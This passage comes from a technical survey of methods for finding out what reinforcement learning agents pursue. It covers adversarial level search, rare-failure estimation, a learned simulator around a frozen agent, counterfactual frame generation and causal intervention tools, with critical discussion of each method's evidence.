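$$M(w)=P_\pi(\text{wall, no coin}\mid w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{\text{ref}}(\text{coin}\mid w)\ge 0.9$$

The condition requires a reference agent, trained with coins in random places, to collect the coin at least nine times in ten. Without it, the search would soon find a level with the coin on an unreachable ledge. The condition still isn't quite enough, since the reference agent may have skills that the agent under study lacks. It would be safer to allow only coins that require jumps the agent under study routinely makes elsewhere.

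Even then, one such level is weak evidence of a preference, because a preference is a tendency across many levels and a search shows only that a particular level exists. An agent that doesn't respond to coins will still pick some up and miss others by chance, and a long enough search would find examples of both. Once the analyst has found the kind of level in which one outcome can occur without the other, they should sample many such levels at random and count how often each outcome occurs.

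Everett and colleagues' retraining experiments show how easily an agent's opportunities can be mistaken for its preferences. They gave one harvester a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. This agent used the beam heavily when trained in ordinary layouts. The team then searched for layouts in which nobody got hit and trained new agents only in those. When the new agents were tested in ordinary layouts, conflict (the time that agents spent out of the game) fell from 0.51 to 0.05, and equality of harvests rose from 0.33 to 0.78.

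The team describe the new agents as fairer, but the peaceful layouts typically had walls that shut the armed agent away from the others. By the team's own account, that agent never learned that firing the beam could raise its reward. For now it behaves like an agent that cares about fairness, but more training in open fields might well bring the old behaviour back. The search also selected for low conflict and returned worlds where conflict was impossible, so we can't tell from those worlds whether an agent would refrain from firing if it could.

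The racing agent's behaviour is ambiguous in another way. A new agent trained on tracks where the old one usually crashed had a crash rate of 4% on ordinary tracks, compared with 11% for the old agent. But it drove more slowly and earned 5% less of the reward on which both were trained. At 300 points a crash, it saved about 21 points per episode by crashing less, so it must have lost more than that by driving more slowly. Some of the old agent's crashes may therefore reflect a trade between speed and safety that the reward encouraged, and a search for low-reward tracks would not distinguish them from failures to steer.

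### Searches for rare failures

Two other groups, with some members in common, were studying worst cases at about the same time. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) wanted to find failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. One of their agents, a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Its training took fewer than 300,000 episodes, and a test with that many random episodes would still have had about a 6% chance of showing no falls.

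They trained a second network to predict, from the starting conditions *x*, the probability of failure:

$$f_*(x)=P(\text{failure}\mid x)$$

The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough data for training such a predictor. The team instead used records from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often, and assumed that those failures were related to the finished agent's. They then drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. The median search took 5 episodes for driving and 33 for the humanoid, compared with about 1,000 and 110,000 for random testing. The team reported that this reduced the number of episodes needed by factors of 198 and 3,100.

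Unlike a search that reports only its worst world, the method also gives an unbiased estimate of how often the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues sample risky conditions more often than they occur, then give each failure less weight to compensate:

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t,\qquad q(x)\propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

Here *p* is the natural distribution of starting conditions, *q* is the one used for testing, *f* is the learned predictor, and $c_t$ is 1 if run *t* fails. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.25 on a hard track and 0.0001 on an easy one. The square roots are 0.5 and 0.01, so testing favours the hard track by a factor of 50, and a failure on the easy track counts 50 times as much as one on the hard track. An inaccurate *f* makes the estimate noisier but not biased, provided *f* is never zero where failures can happen. Estimating the driving agent's failure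 rate to within a factor of three, with 95% probability, took 750 episodes instead of 11,000.

This is a better measure of reliability than a single worst score, but it's badly suited to finding an unintended goal. Early agents fail mostly because they are clumsy, so a predictor trained on them will direct the search towards situations where clumsy agents struggle. An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal may fail in situations that were no harder than others for the early agents. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures are completely unlike those of earlier agents. They also restrict the search to starting conditions that the training environment could have produced. In CoinRun, a coin in the middle of a level has probability zero under the original training distribution, so the method could not have generated that test.

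The other group, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, studied agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes about as well as people do on average. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, they optimised the maze layout and found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) report in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* that failure rates stayed high even after the researchers removed many of the walls.

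Removing walls is good practice in any search of this kind, because the optimised maze contains many features unrelated to the failure, and each wall that can be removed without changing the result is one fewer candidate explanation. A very simple maze also makes lack of skill a less obvious explanation, since the same agents solve far harder ones. The agents may have been heading for something other than the goal, or they may have been lost. Telling these apart would require checking whether they went to the same sort of place each time.

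The failures also carried over to other agents, including some with quite different architectures. The cause is therefore probably something the agents shared, most plausibly the mazes they trained on, rather than a quirk in one network's weights. An analyst who finds a strange preference in one agent can check for a shared cause by trying the level that revealed it on several others.

### A simulator built around a frozen agent

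Running the real game gives an analyst outcomes but no gradients. If the agent jumps on step 20, the analyst can see what was on screen but can't trace back through the game to find which earlier detail led to the jump. Chiswick, Braun and colleagues tried to get round this by replacing the game with a neural network. Lee Sharkey presented the idea in a set of slides, *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, which also name Joe Kwon, Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco.

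The fullest account of the work, *Saliency as causality*, is a draft with no author's name or date. It is marked as unfinished in its heading, several figures are missing, and the results contain notes to add percentages. The attribution to Sharkey, Braun, Kwon and Chiswick is based on *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, a collection of summaries from a four-month online research programme, which lists them as the team that applied the same method to the same game. Both the slides and the summaries refer to work from 2021, so the project probably dates from around then. The draft reports on some work that the team's summary describes as ongoing, which suggests that the draft came later. The moved-coin experiments by Langosco and colleagues grew out of another project at the same camp.

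The model is a variational autoencoder that produces whole episodes. Its decoder has two parts, a recurrent network that simulates CoinRun and the agent itself, whose weights stay fixed throughout. Only the simulator learns. In its simplest form, such a decoder works as a loop:

$$o_t=D(h_t),\quad a_t=\pi(o_t,m_t),\quad m_{t+1}=U(o_t,m_t),\quad h_{t+1}=F(h_t,a_t)$$

The simulator's state $h_t$ produces a frame $o_t$. The agent combines the frame with its own hidden state $m_t$ to choose an action $a_t$, and updates its hidden state. The action then moves the simulator to its next state. The latent vector determines how the episode begins, and repeating these steps generates the rest of it.

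The agent plays in the simulator as it would in CoinRun, except that the frames come from a network that gradients can pass through. Unlike Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, it doesn't train in the simulator, and it never uses the simulator to plan or to represent its world.

A simulator trained only on one agent's play might learn that agent's habits along with the rules of the game. For example, it might draw a successful jump over a gap whether or not the agent jumped. The team checked for this by having an untrained agent and a fixed program that only jumped to the right play the simulated game, which stayed roughly realistic with both. This is some evidence that the simulator learned the basic physics, but the draft gives no measure of realism, and neither player would have reached many of the situations a skilled one does.

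### Searching for episodes

With both networks fixed, the analyst can adjust the latent vector by gradient descent, as in the search for single frames, except that the target can now depend on the whole episode. The team maximised and minimised the agent's value estimate over a sequence of frames. They also looked for sequences in which the estimate rose or fell, by taking the difference between the two halves of an episode of *n* steps:

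$$T_{\text{rise}}=\frac{2}{n}\Big(\sum_{t>n/2}V_t-\sum_{t\le n/2}V_t\Big)$$

An episode with estimates of 9, 9, 9 and 9 has a high total but a rise of zero. An episode with estimates of 2, 2, 8 and 8 has a lower total but a rise of 6. The first might show an agent waiting beside the end wall, while the second shows how the agent got there, or at least what changed.

A rise needn't mean that anything interesting happened, since an accurate estimate goes up whenever the player gets closer to the coin. A better target for finding surprises would subtract this expected increase:

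$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t$$

Many agents learn from this prediction error, where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t* and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the critic's estimates are accurate, the error is zero throughout a steady approach to the coin. It is strongly negative when the agent falls into a pit that the critic did not predict.

Falling values are more promising, and the draft suggests searching for large drops in the critic's estimate to find unexpected failures. However, the simulator sometimes wrongly continues the game after the player touches the coin. The critic's estimate would then be high just before the coin and might drop sharply as a new stretch of level appeared, so a search for the largest drop could return an agent that had just won.

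The team also searched for episodes in which the agent took a chosen series of actions, such as moving steadily backwards. Such episodes are more informative about the agent's goals than a high value estimate, because they show what the agent does. The test with the permeable wall showed that an actor may not seek out what its critic rates highly. If the search could find situations that make an agent that usually runs right turn back, they would be good evidence against "moves right" as a description of its goal. If it found none, that might be because no such situations exist or because the simulator can't generate them. A simulator trained on ordinary levels, where coins are only at the far end, would probably never place one behind the player.

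The possible gap between actor and critic also affects the draft's proposal to search for episodes in which the agent gives a high value to states that people consider bad, then retrain the agent in the simulator to stop it from behaving that way. This would work only if retraining changed the policy. If it mostly corrected the critic's estimates, the agent could go on behaving as before while the search no longer found such episodes.

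Finally, the team searched for episodes that activate the agent's hidden state. Single neurons were hard to interpret because the same neuron responded to different features in different contexts. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity and find it in animals performing tasks. The team therefore turned to directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, and used principal component analysis to find the ones that account for most of the variation in the neurons' activity. According to the draft, episodes optimised for directions looked more meaningful than those optimised for single neurons, but the list of what the directions correspond to is a placeholder.

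### Tracing an action back through time

An optimised episode shows that a direction and a feature occur together, which isn't enough to establish that one causes the other. The team used saliency maps to look for causes. In a simulated episode, the effect of one frame on the agent's next action has two parts:

$$\frac{d a_{t+1}}{d o_t}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial m_{t+1}}\frac{\partial m_{t+1}}{\partial o_t}}_{\text{through the agent's memory}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial o_{t+1}}\frac{\partial o_{t+1}}{\partial a_t}\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial o_t}}_{\text{through the environment}}$$

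In the first part, the agent sees something and retains it. In the second, what it sees changes its action, the action changes the scene, and the changed scene affects what it does next. In the draft's example, an agent presses a switch and then sees a light come on. No connection inside the agent's network runs from the action to the light, so examining only the network would miss the link. For the agent in the corridor, which remembers by walking along a wall, the first part is zero and the second is the whole explanation.

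In the draft's main example, the agent jumps over a buzzsaw at step 20. The saliency map shows the buzzsaw contributing to the jump in the frames just before it. A direction in the hidden state that responds to buzzsaws also contributes. The team also wanted to explain longer behaviours, such as jumping onto an island in the middle of a chasm. They proposed averaging the simulator's activity and the agent's actions over many instances of a behaviour, then measuring what pushes a new episode towards that average. The draft is missing the passage that should work through the chasm example.

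The draft describes these maps as identifying causes, which claims too much. A gradient measures how the action would respond to a very small change in a pixel or a neuron, and it may not predict the effect of a large change such as removing the buzzsaw. For example, if a spiked wall directly behind the buzzsaw would have made the agent jump anyway, the map may highlight the buzzsaw even though the agent would still jump without it.

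Actions add a further complication because an agent either jumps or it doesn't. A tiny change in the picture almost never changes its choice, so the true gradient is zero. The team got around this by passing gradients through the sampling of actions, which requires an approximation that the draft doesn't specify. Over many steps, the maps depend on that approximation as well as on the simulator.

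### Swapping a buzzsaw for a box

The team's strongest test was to change the agent's hidden state and predict what it would do. In CoinRun, the player can land safely on a box but dies on a buzzsaw. Whenever the agent's network moved the hidden state in the "buzzsaw" direction, the team moved it in the "box" direction instead. If $\Delta m$ is the change in the hidden state at some step, and *b* and *x* are directions of unit length for buzzsaws and boxes, one way to write this is

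$$\Delta m'=\Delta m-(\Delta m\cdot b)\,b+(\Delta m\cdot b)\,x$$

whenever $\Delta m\cdot b$ is positive. The rest of the hidden state stays the same. If the directions mean what the team thought, the agent should now treat buzzsaws as places to land.

According to the draft, the agent jumped onto buzzsaws "much more often", but there are no numbers, only a placeholder note for a bar chart of deaths by buzzsaw and landings on boxes, with and without the swap. For now, the result is the team's impression of the episodes they watched.

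Even a large increase in deaths would need to be compared with a control, because disturbing an agent's memory in almost any way is likely to make it play worse and hit more buzzsaws. The team could have replaced the buzzsaw direction with a random one of the same length and counted deaths again. They could also have checked whether the agent still avoided pits and enemies. If deaths by buzzsaw rose while other deaths stayed level, a general decline in play would not explain the increase well.

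The draft's second example seems to be the wrong way round. The team report that they replaced the direction for "chasm with an island" with the direction for "plain chasm", and that the agent then died in chasms much more often. They explain that it acted as if it were going to land on an island. That explanation fits the opposite replacement, which would make the agent mistake plain chasms for chasms with islands. This may be a wording error, but if the description is accurate, the result doesn't support the interpretation.

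If the buzzsaw result held up, it would show that one part of the agent's memory controls how it responds to a hazard. That would be evidence about what the agent takes an object to be, more than about what it values. An agent that wanted coins and one that wanted to run right would both have reason to avoid buzzsaws, and both would jump onto a buzzsaw they mistook for a box.

### Where the simulated game departs from the real one

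The team simplified CoinRun before simulating it by replacing its background pictures with plain black. The simulated episodes still had visible errors, such as play resuming after the agent reached the coin. CaveFlyer, a game with richer dynamics, seemed too complex for their network to simulate, although they never finished training a simulator for it. They note that the network, with 1,024 recurrent units, was small and old-fashioned, and they expect modern designs to do much better.

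Small errors add up over an episode. A simulator with a 1% chance of losing an object at each step would lose it in about 39% of 50-step episodes. This does the most damage when an agent stores information in its surroundings, because the missing object may be the agent's only record of what it was doing. A search over episodes can also exploit the simulator's errors, as a search over single frames can, and it has many more steps in which to find one.

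In CoinRun, an analyst could check a simulated episode by building the same starting level in the real game and letting the agent play it. If the agent behaves the same way, the simulator's flaws matter little for that episode. Otherwise, the analyst can start looking for the error at the first step where the two versions diverge. The draft reports no such replays, and the wording of the buzzsaw experiment suggests the team counted deaths in simulated episodes too.

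Another limit is that the simulated agent always takes its most likely action, while a real one may choose among several. If the most likely action has a probability of 0.9 at every step, a real agent would take it every time in only about 12% of 20-step episodes, so most of its episodes would differ from the one under study. The team acknowledge that this may exclude a large share of important behaviour. Rare actions matter particularly to anyone looking for failures, since an agent that nearly always brakes in time can still be dangerous.

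The method also needs an agent that gradients can pass through from end to end, which excludes any agent that relies partly on conventional code, such as a route planner. The evolution strategy that Everett and colleagues used needs no gradients, so it could search the same simulator for episodes with such an agent, but the analyst would then have to work out what caused the agent's actions by changing the scene and rerunning it.

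## Finding the smallest change that alters an agent's action

An agent playing Ms Pac-Man could take a short path to a pill in the corner of the maze, but it goes another way. It may be avoiding a ghost, or it may not have learned the route. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler et al., 2023) uses this case to introduce the *counterfactual state*, a version of the frame changed just enough that the agent acts differently. With the ghost removed, the agent takes the short path, so it does know the route. The paper concludes that the agent is afraid of the ghost. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because an agent that cared only about points would also avoid the ghost to stay alive and collect them.

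Searches for extreme frames and episodes can start anywhere in the latent space. A counterfactual search starts from a real frame *s*, in which the agent takes action *a*, and looks for the nearest plausible frame in which it takes another action, $a'$:

$$s'=\arg\min_{x\in\mathcal{P}}\ d(x,s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi(x)=a'$$

*d* is a distance between frames, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of frames the game could plausibly produce, and $\pi(x)$ is the action the agent chooses in frame *x*. Without the distance, any frame in which the agent takes $a'$ would count as an answer. The plausibility condition is needed because the nearest answer may otherwise be the original frame plus noise that happens to change the agent's action. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, by Matthew Olson and colleagues, describes an attempt to adapt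 an existing method that works directly on pixels. The resulting frames either looked identical to the original or had "snow" all over them.

### Redrawing a frame to suit another action

Olson and colleagues studied actor-critic agents that play Atari games from four stacked frames. The agent's last hidden layer holds 256 numbers, $z=A(s)$, and one more layer turns them into action probabilities, $\pi(z)$. Anything in the frames that influences the choice has to pass through $z$, so the team searched for the smallest change in $z$ rather than in the pixels.

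The agent stays frozen while the team train other networks around it on up to 25 million frames of its play. An encoder *E* compresses the current frame into 16 numbers, and a generator *G* redraws the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Left to itself, the generator would ignore the probabilities, because the encoding can contain everything it needs. To prevent this, a discriminator *D* tries to guess the probabilities from the encoding, and the encoder learns to leave it as uncertain as possible. The encoder and generator together minimise

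$$\lVert G(E(s),\pi(A(s)))-s\rVert^2-\lambda H\big(D(E(s))\big)$$

where *H* is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the discriminator's guess. If this works, the 16 numbers describe the scene minus whatever goes with the choice of action, and the generator has to get the rest from the probabilities. Changing the probabilities then changes the picture. A small $\lambda$ gives changes that people can hardly see, and a very large one gives distorted frames.

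A separate autoencoder, with encoder $E_w$ and decoder $D_w$, compresses the agent's hidden layer into 128 numbers. This gives the search a space without the "holes" of a standard autoencoder. The agent's average score stayed the same when it acted on the decompressed version of its hidden layer, so little that matters for play gets lost. With everything trained, the team produce a counterfactual state in four steps:

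1. They pass the real frame through the agent and compress its hidden layer.
2. They use gradient descent to find a nearby compressed vector that makes $a'$ more likely.
3. They decompress that vector and pass it through the agent's last layer, which gives new action probabilities.
4. They give the generator the original 16 numbers and the new probabilities, and it draws the frame.

The search in the second step minimises

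$$\lVert z_w-E_w(A(s))\rVert^2+\log\big(1-\pi(D_w(z_w),a')\big)$$

This only loosely enforces the "smallest" change. Raising the probability of $a'$ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the second term by about 2.2. The compressed vectors all have length one, so the squared distance between two at right angles is 2. The search would therefore accept turning the vector through a right angle to gain that much probability, even if a much smaller turn had already switched the action.

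A more serious weakness is that the procedure never shows the generated picture to the agent. The generator has learned an association between pictures and action probabilities. In Crazy Climber, a game about scaling a building, the counterfactual for climbing showed the climber with his legs placed to move upwards. The agent may respond to the legs, or the legs may look like that because an agent that is about to climb has usually been climbing for several frames already.

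Other examples are easier to accept. In Q*bert, where the player changes the colour of squares by landing on them, the agent would have hopped up and to the left if the square on the right had already been the target colour. In Seaquest, an enemy had to appear on the left before the agent would turn its submarine round and fire. But another Seaquest counterfactual showed two submarines, which never happens in the game.

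### Whether people could spot the broken agent

Olson and colleagues ran two studies with people who weren't experts in machine learning. In one, 30 participants rated frames from Space Invaders on a scale from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, counterfactual states 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the generator 1.93. The difference between real frames and counterfactual states wasn't statistically significant, but that isn't evidence that people couldn't tell them apart, and the gap of nearly one point suggests that they often could.

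The other study had 60 participants and a more useful task. The team trained two Space Invaders agents with nearly equal scores, one of which could not see its own ship. Participants watched a video of each agent and said which one had a malfunction. They then went through 20 explanations, each with the original frame, the changed frame and a highlighted difference, and noted which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. After seeing a tally of their own notes, they answered again. Half of the participants saw counterfactual states, and the rest saw the most similar frame, from 25 million recorded ones, in which the agent had taken a different action.

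| Explanation | Picked the flawed agent before | Picked it after | Named the flaw after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual states | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest recorded frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody had named the flaw from the videos, and guessing both the agent and the object would succeed one time in eight. The recorded frames were realistic, but they often differed from the original in a dozen irrelevant ways, and participants said they were confusing. So for this purpose, a slightly wrong picture close to the original was more useful than a real one further from it, though the fall from 63% to 47% could be due to chance.

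The team set $\lambda$ to 100 for the flawed agent to make its changes visible, while 50 worked well for most of their agents. Some participants may therefore have told the agents apart by how much the pictures changed. That wouldn't explain why 60% correctly named the ship, which stayed in the same place in every counterfactual for the flawed agent.

This method is particularly well suited to detecting that an agent is blind to an object, since the generator isn't driven to alter things that don't vary with the action. It is harder to find out what an agent that can see the object is trying to achieve.

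### Changing a forecast instead of an action

Yeh and colleagues use an autoencoder that reconstructs the observation and predicts outcomes from the same latent vector. They look for a nearby scene with a different outcome, where the outcome is the agent's value estimate, its confidence (how concentrated its action probabilities are) or its riskiness (the gap between the best and worst results it predicts for its available actions).

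An edit that targets an outcome can be quite different from one that targets an action. Suppose an agent has two actions with Q-values of 5.0 and 4.9. Changing them to 4.9 and 5.0 flips the action but leaves the best available value at 5.0. Changing them to 9.0 and 4.0 nearly doubles the best value without changing the action. In one StarCraft II scene, adding another target for the agent to capture raised the value estimate. This shows that the extra target is associated with a higher estimate, but in an actor-critic agent, what raises the estimate may not be what the actor pursues.

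The team search in two ways. The gradient method nudges the latent vector in whatever direction moves the predicted outcome the right way, corrects for plausibility, and repeats until the outcome has changed enough. The interpolation method first finds the most similar recorded scene with the desired outcome, then moves from the original's latent vector $z_q$ towards that scene's vector $z_n$:

$$z_\alpha=(1-\alpha)z_q+\alpha z_n$$

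It stops at the first $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 at which the predicted outcome crosses the threshold. For the value estimate, the threshold was a change of two standard deviations. The results for StarCraft II, over 600 queries, were:

| Method | Difference from the original | Anomaly score | Queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest recorded scene | 1,746 | 7.5 | 100% |
| Interpolation | 1,235 | 30.4 | 67% |
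| Gradient | 83 | 33.7 | 97% |

The gradient method's scenes are more than twenty times closer to the original than the recorded scenes are, but they are odder. When the team trained the autoencoder on pictures first and added the predictors afterwards, the gradient method produced an answer to only 81% of queries, and the number of anomalous scenes rose from 46 to 107. The plausibility correction helped this method much less, cutting anomalous scenes from 48 to 46.

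However, the same predictor guides the search and determines whether the outcome has changed, so the 97% measures how often the search changed the predicted outcome, not how the agent itself would respond. The evaluation also included no user study.

### Translating frames between actions

Huber and colleagues treat the problem as one of image translation. Networks of a type called StarGAN can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while keeping the background. Here, all the frames in which the agent goes left form one category, those in which it goes right another, and so on. A generator receives a frame and a desired action. Besides judging realism, the discriminator guesses which action the agent would take. To discourage needless edits, translating the frame back again must restore the original:

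$$\mathcal{L}_{rec}=\lVert s-G(G(s,a'),a)\rVert_1$$

This method requires only recorded frames labelled with actions, not access to the agent's network. Cleaning the recordings mattered a good deal. It involved removing duplicates, dropping frames where the action was random, and evening out the number of frames per action. For one agent, skipping these steps lowered the share of pictures that produced the intended action from 59% to 45%.

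They then showed the pictures to the agents, a step the earlier procedure left out. Their own pictures produced the intended action 46% to 70% of the time, depending on the agent. Pictures from Olson and colleagues' method did so 17% to 28% of the time, which is not far from guessing among five or six actions.

Their user study bears more directly on what an agent values. They trained three Ms Pac-Man agents on different reward functions. The standard one rewards eating blue ghosts most, another rewards only power pills, and the third rewards each step survived. Participants saw five frames from each agent's play and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy. Out of three points, participants who saw only the frames averaged 0.80, those who also saw Olson and colleagues' counterfactuals averaged 1.18, and those who saw the new counterfactuals averaged 1.65.

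Two features of the study make this result less certain. First, each group started with about 30 people, but only 23 remained in the best-scoring group. The team excluded anyone who never looked at a counterfactual, a rule that could not remove anyone from the comparison group. Second, the answer key was based on the reward functions, so it is correct only if each agent had learned to pursue what it was rewarded for, and the CoinRun agent had not.

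The understanding participants gained didn't help them choose which agent should play for points or for survival. They also weren't more satisfied with the counterfactuals, and some complained about visual errors.

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, generate all four of the frames an agent receives, so that the picture can include motion. Their generator also receives a saliency map *m* and pays a penalty for changes outside the salient regions:

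$$\mathcal{L}_{fuse}=\lVert(s-s')\odot(1-m)\rVert_1$$

In a highway simulator, this cut the share of altered pixels from 78% to 55%. Adding a term that trained the generator to predict the saliency map of its own output also raised the success rate to 100%. Fewer changes make a picture easier to read, but if the saliency map misses something the agent relies on, the generator will also tend to leave it unchanged, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

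The published figures can be set side by side, but not ranked:

| Method | Intended action produced | Share of the picture changed | Realism | Help to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 17–28% in Huber's tests, 71–100% in Samadi's | 6–68% in Huber's tests, 53–99% in Samadi's | rated 4.00, real frames 4.97 | 57% to 90% spotted the flawed agent |
| Huber and colleagues | 46–70% in their own tests, 25–85% in Samadi's | 3–55% in their own tests, 20–100% in Samadi's | participants complained of errors | 1.65 points out of 3, against 0.80 |
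| Samadi and colleagues | 39–100% | 14–61% | mixed scores | not tested |

There is wide disagreement over Olson and colleagues' method. Samadi and colleagues' version reached a 100% success rate on Space Invaders and Ms Pac-Man with two of the three agents, but they noticed that it did so by producing repeated scenes. A generator could get a perfect success rate by memorising one frame per action and returning it regardless of the original, so success rates are only meaningful alongside a measure of the distance between the original and altered frames.

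The distance between the original and altered images can also mislead. In a roundabout simulator, Huber and colleagues' method changed 100% of the pixels by a tiny average amount and still produced the intended action 82% of the time with one agent. A faint pattern across the whole image that fools the network could explain such results, although the printed examples also show cars fading or leaving the road.

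### Replays, sequences and diffusion

Few methods so far explain an agent's action by generating a counterfactual state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only five, three of them based on generative adversarial networks. It reproduces a counterfactual state from Ms Pac-Man in which the agent would supposedly move left, but Ms Pac-Man is missing from the maze.

One way to avoid impossible scenes is to generate counterfactuals by running the environment. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares a version of GANterfactual-RL with three forms of RACCER, which searches for a sequence of actions leading to a state where the agent would choose differently. One form looks ahead from the current state, and another goes back a few steps and replays the past. The agent moved bicycles between five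 docking stations, using 38 features such as stock, weather and day of the week. All the methods found a counterfactual for 99 of 100 states. RACCER's were all plausible, but 18% of those from the generative network broke simple rules, such as a station holding more bicycles than it has room for. The generative network took hours to train but then produced each counterfactual in under a millisecond, compared with between 35 seconds and three minutes for RACCER.

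A replay can only show changes that the agent's actions and the passage of time can bring about. Moving bicycles can't turn a working day into a holiday, so an analyst who wants to know whether holidays affect the agent's choices may have to wait for one in the simulation. Gajcin and colleagues didn't test whether any of the explanations help people.

Other recent work changes the actions and keeps the starting state fixed. *ACTER* (2024) looks for sequences of actions that would have avoided a failure, and found one for 89% of failures in a highway simulator. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the smallest adjustment to actions such as doses or steering angles that gives a better outcome. Both methods show what the agent could have done, which is useful for repairing it, but they reveal little about what in the scene made it act as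 it did. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) changes the state instead. A user names the action they expected, and a model that runs backwards in time generates the earlier state in which the agent should have preferred that action.

For image classifiers, the field has largely moved to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image a little at a time. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how to steer this process. At each step the model predicts the noise $\epsilon_\theta$ in the current image $x_t$, and the classifier's gradient shifts that prediction towards the desired label $y'$:

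$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t)-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y'\mid x_t)$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ records how much of the original signal remains. *FiRe* (2026) attributes the popularity of these models to their strong sense of what real images look like. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, confine the edits to regions that affect the decision and report a speed-up of more than thirty times over their baseline.

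An agent's action probabilities could replace the classifier's labels in that formula. However, these papers are about explaining classifiers, and their results may not hold for agents. A generative model for agents would have to learn from game frames, keep several frames consistent with one another, and preserve objects only a few pixels wide, such as a ball or bullet.

### Two ways to stop a pickup

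Even with a perfect generator, the smallest change may not be unique. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) finds all the minimal counterfactuals without a generator, in games whose states consist of a few separate variables. Starting from the real state, it tries every state one unit of change away, then every state two units away, and so on. Each counterfactual is correct because the search checks what the agent actually does in each state.

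In one of their examples, a trained agent drives a taxi on a small grid. The taxi is on the same square as the passenger, and the agent picks the passenger up. These are some of the states one unit away:

| Change | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| None | picks up |
| The taxi is one square further along | drives |
| The passenger is at another landmark | drives |
| The passenger wants to go to a different landmark | picks up |

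The agent most likely responds to whether the taxi and the passenger are in the same place. Moving either one is a minimal edit that changes the action, so neither position is the sole cause. An analyst who saw only the edit to the taxi might conclude that the agent picks up passengers on that particular square, while one who saw only the edit to the passenger might conclude that it responds to the passenger's position and not the taxi's. One could test this by moving both to the same new landmark, where a competent agent should pick up the passenger again even though two things have changed.

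Which changes are minimal also depends on how the analyst measures their size. Here, moving the passenger to a landmark across the grid counts as one unit, the same as moving the taxi one square. If the analyst measured both in squares, only the taxi's move would be minimal, and the explanation would no longer include the passenger.

The opposite problem arises when an action has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose a car that brakes for red lights and for pedestrians now faces both. It would still brake if only one were removed, so the smallest edit that makes it drive on removes both. Someone shown that edit could easily think that the car brakes only when the two occur together.

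Most generative methods return a single answer, and the choice of answer may be arbitrary. *BXRL* (2026) notes that a related search, for the smallest change to the policy itself, can find different, equally small changes depending on where it starts. An analyst can restart a search several times and collect the distinct answers. *ACTER* is designed to produce varied alternatives, which lie further from the original than those of methods limited to changing one action. But those methods avoided only 15% to 53% of the highway failures, far fewer than *ACTER* did.

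### When everything changes at once

Features that nearly always occur together in a generator's recordings, like the coin and the wall in CoinRun, also tend to change together in its edits. In the highway simulator, Samadi and colleagues looked for edits that would make an accelerating car slow down, and their generator surrounded it with cars in every lane. To make the car change to the left lane, the generator blocked both the lane ahead and the lane on the right. The team take these edits as a sign that the agent's policy is rational. The edits are consistent with a rational policy, but a single car in front might have been enough in both cases. If the agent mostly slowed down in heavy traffic, the generator will have learned to draw heavy traffic.

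*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) illustrates the general rule with a robot's grasp. Comparing two grasps reveals the effect of the grasp only if the object's mass, friction and lighting stay the same. Likewise, if a ghost disappears from a maze together with several pills, a change in the agent's action can't be attributed to the ghost alone.

The obvious remedy is to undo the changes one at a time and see when the action changes back. This is practical for small edits. In the bicycle example, the generative network changed about 26 of the 38 features (69%), and there are about 67 million ways to undo some of those changes and keep the rest. The RACCER variant that changed the fewest features changed about 12, which leaves about 4,000 combinations. Undoing a single change can also make a plausible state implausible. If the edit added bicycles to one station and reduced the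 number elsewhere, undoing only the reduction increases the total number of bicycles, and the agent's response to that may have little to do with its normal behaviour.

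## Changing one environment variable at a time

Generated edits often change several features of a scene together. An analyst with access to the environment's program can avoid this by changing one variable and leaving the rest alone. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) set out this approach in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, using six experiments on small grid worlds. They recorded what each agent did without looking inside its network.

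### A simulator that can rewind and branch

The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and continue differently. The team released its simulator as Google DeepMind's *agent debugger*. At each step it saves the state of the world, the agent's memory and random seed, and the last action. The analyst can go back to a saved step and move an object, replace a floor tile or force the agent's next few actions before resuming the episode. Running the original and altered versions from the same step gives two episodes that initially differ only in the chosen variable.

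After each change the program redraws the board, so the agent's observation matches the new state. Since no generator has to learn what a pill looks like, the analyst can put a pill where none appears in any recording. This requires an environment written as a program that can save and restore its complete state. The released version supports only one family of two-dimensional grid worlds, and there is no such program for a robot working in a real kitchen.

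The analyst also writes down a causal model, which states what each variable depends on. For three variables that occur in the order *X*, *Y*, *Z*, it could be

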